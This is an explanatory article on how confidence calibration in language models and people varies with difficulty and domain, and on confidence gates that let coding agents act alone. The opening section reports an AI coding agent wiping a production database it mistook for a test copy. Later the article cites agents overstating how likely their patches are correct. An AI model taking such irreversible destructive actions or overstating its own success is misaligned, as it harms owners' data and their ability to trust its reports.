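# How language model confidence goes wrong by difficulty and domain, and what follows when confidence decides whether an AI acts alone

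## What calibration means and why it matters for delegation

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes code and runs commands in a software project. If its owner allows it, it can also change the databases behind a live product, and some of those changes are hard or impossible to reverse. Before making one, the agent can either go ahead or ask first. Its own confidence is an obvious basis for that choice. It might go ahead at 95 percent, for example, and ask at 60. A wrong choice can destroy data. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) described how Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, mistook a production database for the test copy and wiped it. Backups restored only part of the data.

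Using confidence to decide whether an agent takes a delegated action, meaning a step on someone's behalf that nobody approves beforehand, raises two questions. Does a figure such as 95 percent mean the same on a hard task as on an easy one, and the same in case law as in database repair? If not, what goes wrong with those decisions? Psychologists have studied people's confidence since the 1970s and have mostly found that it does not adjust enough to difficulty. The evidence on language models is newer and less settled.

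Both questions concern calibration, the agreement between how confident a judge is and how often it is right at that level of confidence. A judge is calibrated if Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p for every value of p it uses. For example, of the changes the agent is 80 percent confident in, 80 percent should work. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions rather than any single one, because a single change either works or fails, and neither result proves 80 percent wrong. It is also separate from accuracy, since a judge that is right only half the time can be perfectly calibrated.

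### Ten predictions and four measures

Suppose a coding agent proposes ten database changes and estimates the probability that each will succeed. The table below lists its estimates, those of two other judges, and the outcome of each change, all of them invented.

| Database change | Result | Agent | Base-rate forecaster | Ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an index | worked | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
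| Add an optional column | worked | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Rename a column | worked | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Delete an unused table | failed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Change a column's type | failed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Merge duplicate records | worked | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Split a table in two | worked | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Restore deleted rows | failed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Repair links between tables | failed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
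| Move live data to a new server | failed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| **Calibration gap** | | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.40 |
| **ECE** | | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The calibration gap, a measure from psychology, is average confidence minus the share correct. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. The agent's confidence averages 0.60 and half its changes worked, so its gap is +0.10. The measure's weakness is that overconfidence on some changes cancels underconfidence on others. Of the changes the agent made at 0.9 confidence, three in five worked, a gap of +0.30. Of those at 0.3, two in five worked, a gap of −0.10.

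Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this cancellation. It sorts predictions into bands of confidence, takes the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of predictions. For the agent, ECE is ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.20. ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) also report overconfidence in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the bands. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that this choice can change which of two methods scores better.

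The Brier score, which needs no bands, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. A failure at 0.9 scores 0.81 and a success at 0.9 scores 0.01; over the ten changes the agent averages 0.29. The meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by hedging. If an event has true probability p and the forecaster states c, the expected score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest, at zero, when c = p, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the true probability. The original version, in Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), adds the squared errors for rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure.

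Discrimination, a different property from calibration, is how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, when one success and one failure are drawn at random, the success has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins. The ten changes make 25 such pairs. The agent's confidence is higher for the success in nine, lower in four and equal in twelve. Counting a tie as half a win gives 15 out of 25, or 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

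### Calibrated but uninformative, informative but miscalibrated

The base-rate forecaster in the table knows that about half of such changes work and states 0.5 every time. Its calibration gap and ECE are both zero, but its AUROC is exactly chance, so its forecasts don't help an owner identify which change to worry about. Brier noted in the context of weather forecasting that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not establish that forecasts are useful, because the most useful ones lie near 0 and 1. In *CALIBER*, a paper on training models to report confidence, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about judging a language model by ECE alone.

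The ranker has the opposite fault. It gives every success 0.95 and every failure 0.85, so it wins all 25 bets, but its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 40 points. AUROC doesn't measure this gap because it depends only on the order of the confidences. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that raising all of a model's confidences by the same amount leaves its AUROC unchanged. Confidence can also be far too low without lowering AUROC. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes a hypothetical model whose confidence never exceeds 0.001 across 10,000 cases but which still ranks them perfectly.

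The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and a standard decomposition separates them. The score equals a calibration term, minus a term for how far success rates differ between levels of confidence, plus the variance of the outcomes. For the agent, that is 0.05 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.29. For the base-rate forecaster, it is 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The agent's confidence carries some information, but the agent still does worse than a forecaster who knows nothing about individual changes, because its miscalibration adds more to its score than its discrimination subtracts. The ranker scores worst of all, but its fault is easier to fix, because anyone with a record of past results could learn to read 0.95 as "works" and 0.85 as "fails". Relabeling would not help the base-rate forecaster, since it gives every change the same confidence.

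### Getting a number out of a language model

A person can simply be asked. A language model offers several signals, and they need not agree.

A language model produces text in fragments called tokens and assigns each a probability given the text before it. A common way to combine these probabilities into one confidence for an answer, described in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), is to take their geometric mean. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, this is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The result reflects confidence in a particular wording rather than in the answer itself. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, as Lin and colleagues note, but the model divides its probability between them.

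Stated confidence is the probability that a model reports when a user asks for one. It requires no access to the model's internals and works for almost any task, but it tends to be too high. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) found it systematically inflated, particularly in models tuned to follow instructions. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared stated confidence with token probabilities on 2,487 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Whether their answers were right or wrong, the models stated confidence above 80 percent, in multiples of five, with medians from 90 for Llama 3.1-70b to 100 for GPT-3.5. Token probabilities also clustered near the top of the range, but they varied more and were more often high for correct answers than for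 incorrect ones. These are older models, and the comparison mainly shows that a model can contain information about whether its answer is correct that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

The remaining option is to measure agreement among repeated answers. If a model is asked the same question ten times and seven answers match, the confidence is 0.7. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this measure as coarse because its precision depends on the number of samples. With five samples, it can change only in steps of 0.2. A model that makes the same mistake every time also gets a confidence of 1. For agents, it is also hard to decide what counts as agreement, because two database scripts can have the same effect even when every line differs, while changing one word can reverse what a script does.

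Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that evaluators should always say which signal they are testing, because a model can have good token probabilities and poor stated confidence, or the reverse. Stated confidence matters most for delegation because the people and other programs that use the agent's output usually get only the text.

### Before the attempt and after it

When a model is asked for its confidence matters as much as how it is asked. Before an attempt, the model has only the task, so its confidence should equal the share of its attempts that would succeed. Afterward it also has its reasoning and answer, so its confidence should be the probability that this particular answer is right. Finlay and colleagues write these two probabilities as P(correct | task) and P(correct | task, reasoning, answer). If a model solves a problem on six tries out of ten, its confidence beforehand should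 be 0.6 every time. Afterward, an ideal judge would report something near 1 on the six successful tries and near 0 on the four failed ones. Both sets of numbers are calibrated, but only the later set distinguishes the successful tries from the failed ones.

The distinction goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study that separated P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question, from P(True), the probability that a given answer is correct. Which estimate an owner needs depends on which step could do harm. If an agent can safely draft a database script and only running it is dangerous, the owner needs the agent's confidence in the finished script. If starting could itself do harm, the owner needs the estimate before the agent begins. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable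 Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) studies this second case.

An estimate made after a task can be much less accurate than one made before it, even though it rests on more information. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) tested people and chatbots on identifying 20 quick sketches and had them estimate their own scores before and after. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, got an average of 0.93 right. It had predicted 10.03 beforehand, and it estimated 14.40 afterward, having received no feedback on its answers.

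### Difficulty and domain

Difficulty is one minus the probability that a particular judge succeeds at a particular task, so it depends on both the judge and the task. In the sketch study, people recognized 12.38 of the 20 drawings on average and ChatGPT recognized 12.50, but the same drawings were close to impossible for Gemini. Rankings of difficulty can differ too. In a trivia game that Cash and colleagues also ran, the questions that people tended to get right bore no reliable relation to those that any of four models got right, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.21. The game had only 22 questions, so a modest relation could have gone undetected. On the sketches, the same words tended to be hard for people and ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87. Human intuition about what is hard may therefore be a good guide to what is hard for a model in some kinds of task but not others.

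A model that reports low confidence on hard questions may have learned only which questions are hard in general, and not which ones it can answer itself. Kadavath and colleagues raised this concern about their own results and tested it with two models of similar ability but different training data. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, which suggests that at least part of the signal was specific to the model.

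Some researchers define difficulty by the task instead. Michael and colleagues built a test in which models guess a person's age at death to within a set number of years, and defined difficulty as one minus the best score any answer could achieve. This scale does not depend on anyone's opinion, but it measures difficulty for an ideal judge, and a weak model may find a question far harder than the scale implies.

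A domain is a group of tasks that share a subject or kind of work, such as case law or database repair. Domains usually differ in difficulty too, so the effects of domain and difficulty are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90 percent of routine changes to a database's structure and 50 percent of data repairs, and is far more overconfident about the repairs. The cause may be the subject, or the agent may be just as overconfident about anything it gets right half the time. Only comparing domains at equal success rates can separate these explanations. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) partly does this by testing eight domains at two levels of difficulty. But it sets those levels by benchmark, so a task labeled hard has that label for all twelve models, whether strong or weak.

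### The confidence gate

A confidence gate is a rule that lets a system act alone when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise makes it defer by asking, handing over or stopping. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe a version for coding agents that accepts work automatically when the estimated chance of success is high and sends the rest to human reviewers. They warn that poor calibration makes such delegation dangerous. In their study of 100 demanding programming tasks, agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average 73 percent chance that a finished patch was correct, but only 35 percent of the patches were correct.

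The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong action is compared with an unnecessary question. At any threshold, the gate relies on both of the properties that the table separates. With a threshold of 0.8, the agent acts alone on five of the ten changes and fails on two, where an owner who took 0.9 at face value would have expected one failure in ten. The base-rate forecaster asks about everything, which is safe but saves no work. The ranker acts on all ten and fails on five, though a threshold of 0.9 would have stopped every failure and let every success through.

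Using a single threshold also assumes that a given confidence corresponds to the same success rate in every domain. Suppose that 0.9 confidence corresponds to 95 percent success on structural changes and 60 percent on data repairs. Among actions approved at that confidence, one in twenty structural changes and two in five data repairs will fail, and the owner can't tell from the confidence score which domain has the higher failure rate. There is little published data to help the owner check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and safety results but no measurement of calibration.

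## How human confidence varies with difficulty and domain

Most of what psychologists know about calibration comes from one kind of test. Participants read a question with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, pick one, and state the probability that they are right, from 50 percent for a pure guess to 100 percent for certainty.

### The hard-easy effect

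In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff used this test to compare sets of general knowledge questions that differed in difficulty. People were overconfident on the harder sets and underconfident on the easier ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff put the crossover between the two at about 80 percent accuracy. Juslin, Winman and Olsson, who regard most of the pattern as a statistical artifact, give a figure of about 75 percent in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000).

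The 1977 study sorted questions by how many participants got them right. This exaggerates the effect, because a run of bad luck on a question makes it look hard and also makes the people who answered it look overconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, therefore fixed difficulty in advance. They used 500 questions that each compared two numbers, such as the populations of Las Vegas and Miami, and assumed that questions with closer numbers were harder. Participants got 81.4 percent right on the half with the larger ratios and 57.8 percent on the other half. The effect still appeared in the twelve people with no training in calibration, who were overconfident by about 6 points over the whole test, though ten of them were underconfident on the easy half.

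Lichtenstein and Fischhoff divided the drop in confidence between the easy and hard halves of the questions by the drop in accuracy. Ideally the two drops are equal and the ratio is 1, while a ratio of 0 means that confidence is the same on both halves. The untrained group averaged 0.37. At that ratio, a person whose accuracy drops by 24 points lowers their confidence by only about 9, so someone perfectly calibrated on the easy questions would be about 15 points overconfident on the hard ones.

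Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tested eight people who worked on calibration research, themselves included. These experts knew that people tend to be overconfident, and they overcorrected, averaging 68 percent confidence while getting 75 percent right. Their ratio of 0.60 was the best of any group but still well short of 1. From each group's results on the two halves, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that the untrained participants would show no overall bias on a test where they got 78 percent right, and the experts on one where they got 58 percent right. Which of two judges is better calibrated therefore depends on how hard the test is.

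In *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, Baranski and Petrusic (1994) found that participants were underconfident when a perceptual judgment was easy and overconfident when it was difficult. This pattern appeared in two experiments on perceptual comparisons and one on detecting gaps. In the first experiment, ten graduate students compared the distances of two lines from a central marker. One distance was 10 percent longer than the other in the easiest pairs and about 3 percent longer in the hardest. Earlier studies had mostly found people underconfident about what they see, which suggested that perception works differently from general knowledge, but that underconfidence may have come from easy tasks.

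Baranski and Petrusic found that as judgments got harder, participants' confidence also got worse at separating their correct answers from their wrong ones. Changing each confidence rating to match the actual accuracy at that rating could not fix this. If the same holds for an AI agent, a confidence threshold for acting alone would be worst at separating right actions from wrong ones when the actions are hardest.

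### Why estimates drift toward expectations

The word "overconfidence" covers three different errors, and Moore and Healy (2008) argue in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that mixing them up has confused the field. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, such as believing you got five questions right when you got three. Overplacement is wrongly believing that you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure of your estimates, as when the ranges someone is 90 percent sure of contain the true answer only half the time.

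The hard-easy effect is about overestimation. But researchers can't distinguish overestimation from overprecision by asking people how confident they are in each answer, because being too sure that an answer is right is both. Moore and Healy therefore asked people to estimate their score on a whole quiz.

Their explanation starts from the fact that people don't know exactly how well they did. People expect a certain score before a quiz, and afterward they have an imperfect impression of how it went. A sensible estimate combines the two. If the impression is surprisingly good, part of the surprise is probably error, so the estimate should be somewhat lower than the impression. It should be somewhat higher if the impression is surprisingly bad.

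In symbols, let m be the score a person expected, y the impression afterward, and w the weight on the expectation:

estimate = w × m + (1 − w) × y, where w = vE / (vS + vL + vE)

Here vS is the variance in how easy quizzes are, vL is the variance between people on the same quiz, and vE is the variance of the errors in the impression. The published formula has vL + vE in the numerator. This must be a slip, because Moore and Healy state that a person whose impression contains no error should believe it, so w must be zero when vE is zero.

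In an invented example, someone expects 5 out of 10 and the variances are vS = 6, vL = 2 and vE = 2, so w is 0.2.

- On an easy quiz she scores 9. Her impression is right on average, so her average estimate is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2, which is 0.8 too low.
- On a hard quiz she scores 1. Her average estimate is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, which is 0.8 too high.

These are calibration gaps of −8 and +8 points. She has no bias toward overrating herself, and her errors would cancel out over all the quizzes she might take.

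She knows even less about how other people did, so her estimate for them stays closer to what she expected. The weight on her expectation is now (vL + vE) / (vS + vL + vE) = 0.4, so she estimates that others scored 7.4 on the easy quiz and 2.6 on the hard one. Even if everyone got the same score as she did, she would believe she beat the others by 0.8 on the easy quiz and trailed them by 0.8 on the hard one. Greater difficulty therefore increases overestimation and reduces overplacement.

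Moore and Healy tested this on 82 participants, who each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes and earned more for accurate estimates. Before each quiz, knowing nothing about it, they expected to score 5.36 on average. The table gives the averages after the quiz but before participants saw the answers. Overplacement is how far people thought they had outscored a randomly chosen earlier participant, minus how far they actually had.

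| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

Estimates moved in the predicted directions, by about 6 percent of the way from the true score to 5.36 on the easy quizzes and about 17 percent on the hard ones. Moore and Healy suggest that people have better information about easy questions. For example, they can tell that they know the capital of the United States, but are less sure whether they named the best-selling album correctly. This would also explain why the crossover came at a score of about 7 rather than at 5.36.

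The errors are small because participants had already taken the quiz. Their predictions beforehand could not account for its difficulty. A prediction of 5.36 is 3.5 points below the average score on easy quizzes and more than 4.6 points above the average on hard ones. If a judge has to commit to an estimate before learning how hard a task is, the hard-easy effect could be several times larger than it is afterward.

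Regression toward an expectation doesn't explain all overconfidence. Moore and Healy also asked participants how likely each possible score was, and used the answers to work out a range that each person was about 90 percent sure contained the true score. It did so 73 percent of the time. This overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty, and Moore and Healy acknowledge that their theory does little to explain it.

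### Weak performers and hard tasks

The hard-easy effect is easily confused with the Dunning-Kruger effect, which is about differences between people. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave students tests of humor, grammar and logic and asked them how they had done compared with others. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning proposed that people who lack a skill also lack the means to notice their mistakes.

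Kruger and Dunning compared people of different skill on the same test, whereas the hard-easy effect is found by comparing tests of different difficulty. It appears even when the same people take both tests, as they did in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's study and in Moore and Healy's. The two results also tend to use different measures, since Kruger and Dunning's best-known figures are about rank and the hard-easy effect is about the share of answers that are right.

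People can seem overconfident or underconfident depending on whether they are judging their score or their rank. On hard tasks, they tend to overestimate their scores but rank themselves below average. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their scores but rank themselves above average. Burson, Larrick and Soll also make this point in *Social Comparison and Confidence*. In one experiment that Moore and Healy cite, students facing a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon gave themselves an average 6 percent chance of beating a fellow student. On a test like that, the weakest students would be roughly right about their rank, while the strongest would rank themselves too low.

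In Moore and Healy's data, among people taking the same quiz, those who overestimated their scores more also tended to overplace themselves more (average correlation 0.29). But across the 18 quizzes, the ones that produced more overestimation produced less overplacement (correlation −0.64).

The two effects overlap because a test that is easy for most of the class can be hard for a weak student. One low score with high confidence therefore fits either explanation. To separate the effects, researchers need several people to each attempt several tasks.

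### Different subjects at the same accuracy

If only difficulty mattered, a person would be equally overconfident in any two subjects where they got the same share of questions right. *Stability and variability in the realism of confidence judgments over time* (Jonsson and Allwood, 2003) comes close to testing this directly. In the study, 79 Swedish high-school students took a vocabulary test and a test of logical and spatial reasoning on three occasions, two weeks apart. Both tests came from the Swedish university entrance exam and offered five answers to each question.

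The students got 46.2 percent right on the third vocabulary test and 46.1 percent right on the first reasoning test, but their confidence was 1 point too high in vocabulary and 10 points too high in reasoning. Across all occasions, the gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from −3 to +1 points in vocabulary and from +10 to +13 in reasoning, while accuracy stayed between 43 and 50 percent. Difficulty can't explain a difference that large. Accuracy in the two domains differed most on the second occasion, by 7 points. If the students had reported the same confidence on every question regardless of difficulty, the two gaps would have differed by only 7 points, but they differed by 15.

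Jonsson and Allwood had predicted the direction of this difference. A vocabulary question only requires recognizing a synonym, while a reasoning question takes several steps. They expected the information gathered during those steps to raise confidence whether or not the answer was right. The result fits their explanation, but the tests also differed in length and time limit, and the study didn't vary the number of steps separately. A third of the original 120 students dropped out.

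*Overconfidence* (Klayman, Soll and colleagues, 1999) reports three experiments designed to remove statistical effects that can look like psychological ones. Overconfidence varied systematically with a question's topic, such as famous mountains or tourist cities, but not with its difficulty. If these findings are right, some of what looks like a hard-easy effect in other studies may come from differences between topics, or from statistical effects rather than any difference in judgment.

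The format of the question mattered even more in their experiments. People showed little general overconfidence when choosing between two answers, but a great deal when giving a range that they were, say, 90 percent sure contained the answer. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of early research, also reports that people's ranges miss the true value 20 to 50 percent of the time when they should miss it only 2 percent of the time. The same person can therefore look well calibrated or badly overconfident depending on the question's format.

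Klayman and colleagues also found stable differences between individuals, but later evidence is mixed on how far these carry over across kinds of task. In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore (2024) had people forecast baseball results, solve visual puzzles and guess weights. Overestimation and overplacement were not stable across the tasks, though overprecision may have been, depending on how they measured it. Someone who overestimates their work in one field may therefore not do so in another.

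### What well-calibrated professions have in common

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. As early as 1906, W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, proposed attaching a number to every forecast to show how far to trust it. In 1976 Lichtenstein and colleagues described forecasters as "quite well calibrated", but concluded that most other people were poorly calibrated on most tasks. Some data suggested that forecasters also avoided the usual overconfidence when giving temperature ranges. Later studies found little or no overconfidence among expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers.

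In a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead, doctors examining patients with coughs estimated a much higher chance of pneumonia than the share of patients who turned out to have it. Some of the overestimation may have been caution, since missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

Expertise alone evidently doesn't make confidence reliable. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident when they were right. But they were at least as confident as the nonexperts when they were wrong, and their confidence was similarly poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

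A common explanation for the difference is the conditions of the work. A forecaster predicts rain every day, knows how often it rains at that time of year, and finds out the next day whether the forecast was right. A doctor sees a wider mix of problems and may never learn what happened to a patient who went home. This is plausible, but comparing professions can't establish it, because forecasters differ from doctors in many other ways. Lichtenstein and colleagues could not tell whether forecasters did well on temperatures because of training, experience, the instructions they received or the nature of temperature itself.

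Experiments that tested feedback more directly found modest effects. Baranski and Petrusic told participants after each difficult trial whether they had been right. This improved how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones but did not improve their calibration. Moore and Healy's participants saw their true scores after every quiz, and their estimates got no better over 18 rounds. That fits Moore and Healy's theory, because participants can't tell from past scores how hard the next quiz will be.

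Feedback on people's overall calibration has worked better than feedback on single answers. In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people answered sets of 200 questions and received a personal report on their calibration after each set. Their calibration improved, and three sessions produced the same pattern of learning as eleven. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants had already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before the training.

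When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested many of these people on the 500 questions sorted by difficulty, the trained group had the best calibration scores. But its confidence responded to difficulty no better than that of untrained people, with a ratio of 0.30 against 0.37. The trained group would have shown no overall bias on a test where it got about 63 percent right, close to the 67 percent it had scored in its last training session. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that the group had been lucky to get a test about as hard as the ones it had practiced on. Weather forecasters might also owe some of their calibration to facing a steady level of difficulty, since the difficulty of predicting rain in one place varies less than the difficulty of the cases a doctor sees.

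## When a hard-easy pattern is real and when measurement produces it

To find a hard-easy effect, researchers compare the calibration gap with the share of answers that are correct. Because the gap is itself calculated from that share, an unlucky score makes a test look harder and the people who took it look more overconfident. Juslin and colleagues describe this problem and two others, each of which can produce the pattern in people whose judgment is sound. How much of the effect remains after correcting for these problems matters to anyone who relies on confidence, because only an error of judgment will recur on the next set of tasks.

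### Errors at the ends of the scale

On a two-choice test, average confidence must fall between 50 and 100 percent, so people who get half of the questions right can't be underconfident on average, and people who get everything right can't be overconfident. Random slips in using the scale push the first group toward overconfidence and the second toward underconfidence, because a person who is guessing can only slip upward from 50 and a person who is certain can only slip downward from 100.

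Someone who has calibrated beliefs and reports them without error has an expected gap of zero on every set. Someone who marks the scale at random averages 75 percent on every set, which gives a gap of +25 points at 50 percent accuracy, zero at 75 and −25 at 100. Real people fall in between, and Juslin and colleagues estimated where by fitting a model to almost 40,000 responses from their own laboratory. The model assumes that people have perfectly calibrated beliefs and adds a random error to each report. In the best fit, these errors had a standard deviation of about 14 points. Errors of that size alone would make people 6 points overconfident at 50 percent accuracy and 6 points underconfident at 100 percent.

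Because a confidence scale runs only from 0 to 100 percent, a judge that always fails can't be underconfident, and one that always succeeds can't be overconfident.

### A calibrated group that shows the effect

Accuracy is also used to calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy, and this overlap causes problems even if nobody makes a mistake. Juslin and colleagues illustrate this with four invented cases, each with a true accuracy of 75 percent and an average confidence of 75 percent. The version below presents the cases as four people who each answer 20 questions, and adds a second round with 20 new questions.

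| Person | Confidence | Right, round 1 | Gap, round 1 | Right, round 2 | Gap, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 16 | −5 | 14 | +5 |
| B | 75% | 14 | +5 | 14 | +5 |
| C | 75% | 16 | −5 | 16 | −5 |
| D | 75% | 14 | +5 | 16 | −5 |

All four people are equally able and perfectly calibrated, and their scores differ only by luck. Yet in round 1, the two who got 14 right look overconfident by 5 points, and the two who got 16 right look underconfident by 5. The correlation between accuracy and the gap is −1, the strongest hard-easy effect possible, and the crossover from overconfidence to underconfidence is at 75 percent accuracy. The correlation between accuracy in round 1 and the gap in round 2 is zero.

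In real data, average confidence also contains some chance error, which weakens the correlation. But accuracy usually contains more, because each answer counts as either 0 or 1 and a quiz may happen to include unusually many questions on which a sensible guess fails.

Klayman and colleagues used the idea behind the second round as a remedy. They split the questions in two, measuring difficulty on one half and the gap between confidence and accuracy on the other. A calibrated judge then shows no hard-easy effect on average. But this method tends to understate a real effect, because luck still affects the measure of difficulty. If luck accounts for half the variance in measured accuracy, the measured slope will be half as steep as the true one.

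### Regression

The third problem is regression to the mean. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. So the question sets with the lowest accuracy will tend to have low confidence, but not as low as their accuracy.

*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) explains how random error can contribute to two findings that seem to contradict each other. Studies that grouped judgments by the true probability of an event generally found people too cautious, while studies that grouped them by stated confidence often found people overconfident.

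Suppose someone answers equal numbers of questions on which they have a 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent chance of being right, and each confidence report is randomly 10 points too high or too low. Their average confidence is exactly right. But they look overconfident at the top of the scale, because every report of 100 percent comes from a question with a 90 percent chance, and underconfident at the bottom, because every report of 50 percent comes from a question with a 60 percent chance.

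Some regression doesn't come from measurement. If people are overconfident on hard subjects every time they are tested, more data won't remove the pattern. Juslin and colleagues accept that this kind of regression is more genuine but doubt that it reveals a bias in thinking. A common explanation of overconfidence is that people search their memory for evidence that supports their answer. Juslin and colleagues ask whether the search would turn to opposing evidence as soon as accuracy passed 75 percent.

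### Representative and selected questions

Another objection concerns how researchers choose their questions. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed that people who don't know an answer rely on cues they have learned from experience. Asked which of two German cities is larger, they try one cue after another, starting with the most reliable, until one separates the cities. One cue is whether a city has a team in the top soccer league. Among West German cities of more than 100,000 people, when only one of a pair had a team, that city was larger 91 percent of the time. Someone who has learned this would choose the city with the team and be 91 percent confident. If no cue helped, they would guess and say they were 50 percent confident.

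On a random sample of city pairs, this person is calibrated. But quiz writers like surprising answers. If the soccer cue fails on a third of the pairs in a quiz, the same person still reports 91 percent confidence, gets 67 percent right and looks 24 points overconfident. Psychologists call this the ecological argument because it attributes the error to a mismatch between the test and the environment people learned from. *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (Gigerenzer, 1991) goes further and argues that this kind of overconfidence doesn't violate probability theory.

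In support of the argument, Gigerenzer and colleagues found overconfidence on general knowledge questions but not on questions about randomly chosen pairs of cities. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky replied in 1992 that people got 72 percent of the city questions right but only 53 percent of the general knowledge questions, so the hard-easy effect could explain the whole difference in overconfidence. They also reported that people were overconfident on three topics about American states, where they answered 68, 51 and 49 percent of the questions correctly.

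Juslin and colleagues object that a test with accuracy near 50 percent will almost inevitably show overconfidence. A researcher could likewise make people appear underconfident by asking only questions that almost everyone gets right. The team collected 130 results from two-choice general knowledge tests. In 35 of these, the researchers had drawn questions at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. Juslin and colleagues classed the other 95 as selected.

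| | Representative questions | Selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Share correct | 72% | 64% |
| Calibration gap | +1 | +9 |
| Average size of gap, ignoring direction | 3 | 10 |
| Gap on harder sets matched at 65% correct | +5 | +10 |

Confidence was the same for both kinds of question and only accuracy differed, as the ecological argument predicts. The last row compares the two kinds at equal accuracy, which tests Griffin and Tversky's reply. People were still about twice as overconfident on selected questions, so difficulty can't explain the whole difference. But Griffin and Tversky were partly right, because people were also overconfident on the harder representative sets. The equal-accuracy comparison uses only 12 of the representative sets, and the studies differed in many other ways, so Juslin and colleagues advise caution about causes.

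### What the corrections leave

The size of a hard-easy effect can be expressed as a slope, the change in the gap for each one-point rise in accuracy. In the review, the slope was −0.72 for selected questions and −0.53 for representative ones, so on representative questions the gap fell by about 5 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy.

Juslin and colleagues then corrected 17 sets of results from their own laboratory, all with representative questions. The slope was −0.63 before correction. Correcting for the ends of the scale alone brought it to −0.41, and splitting the questions in two alone brought it to −0.42. With both corrections it was −0.20, no longer significantly different from zero. At that slope, people would be 3 points overconfident on a set they got half right and 6 points underconfident on a set they got entirely right.

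These numbers are too uncertain to support the conclusion by Juslin and colleagues that the effect is nearly eliminated. The 95 percent confidence interval for the corrected slope runs from −0.47 to +0.07, which includes both no effect and most of the original effect. Splitting the questions also makes a real effect look smaller, and Juslin and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate when one correction is applied on top of another.

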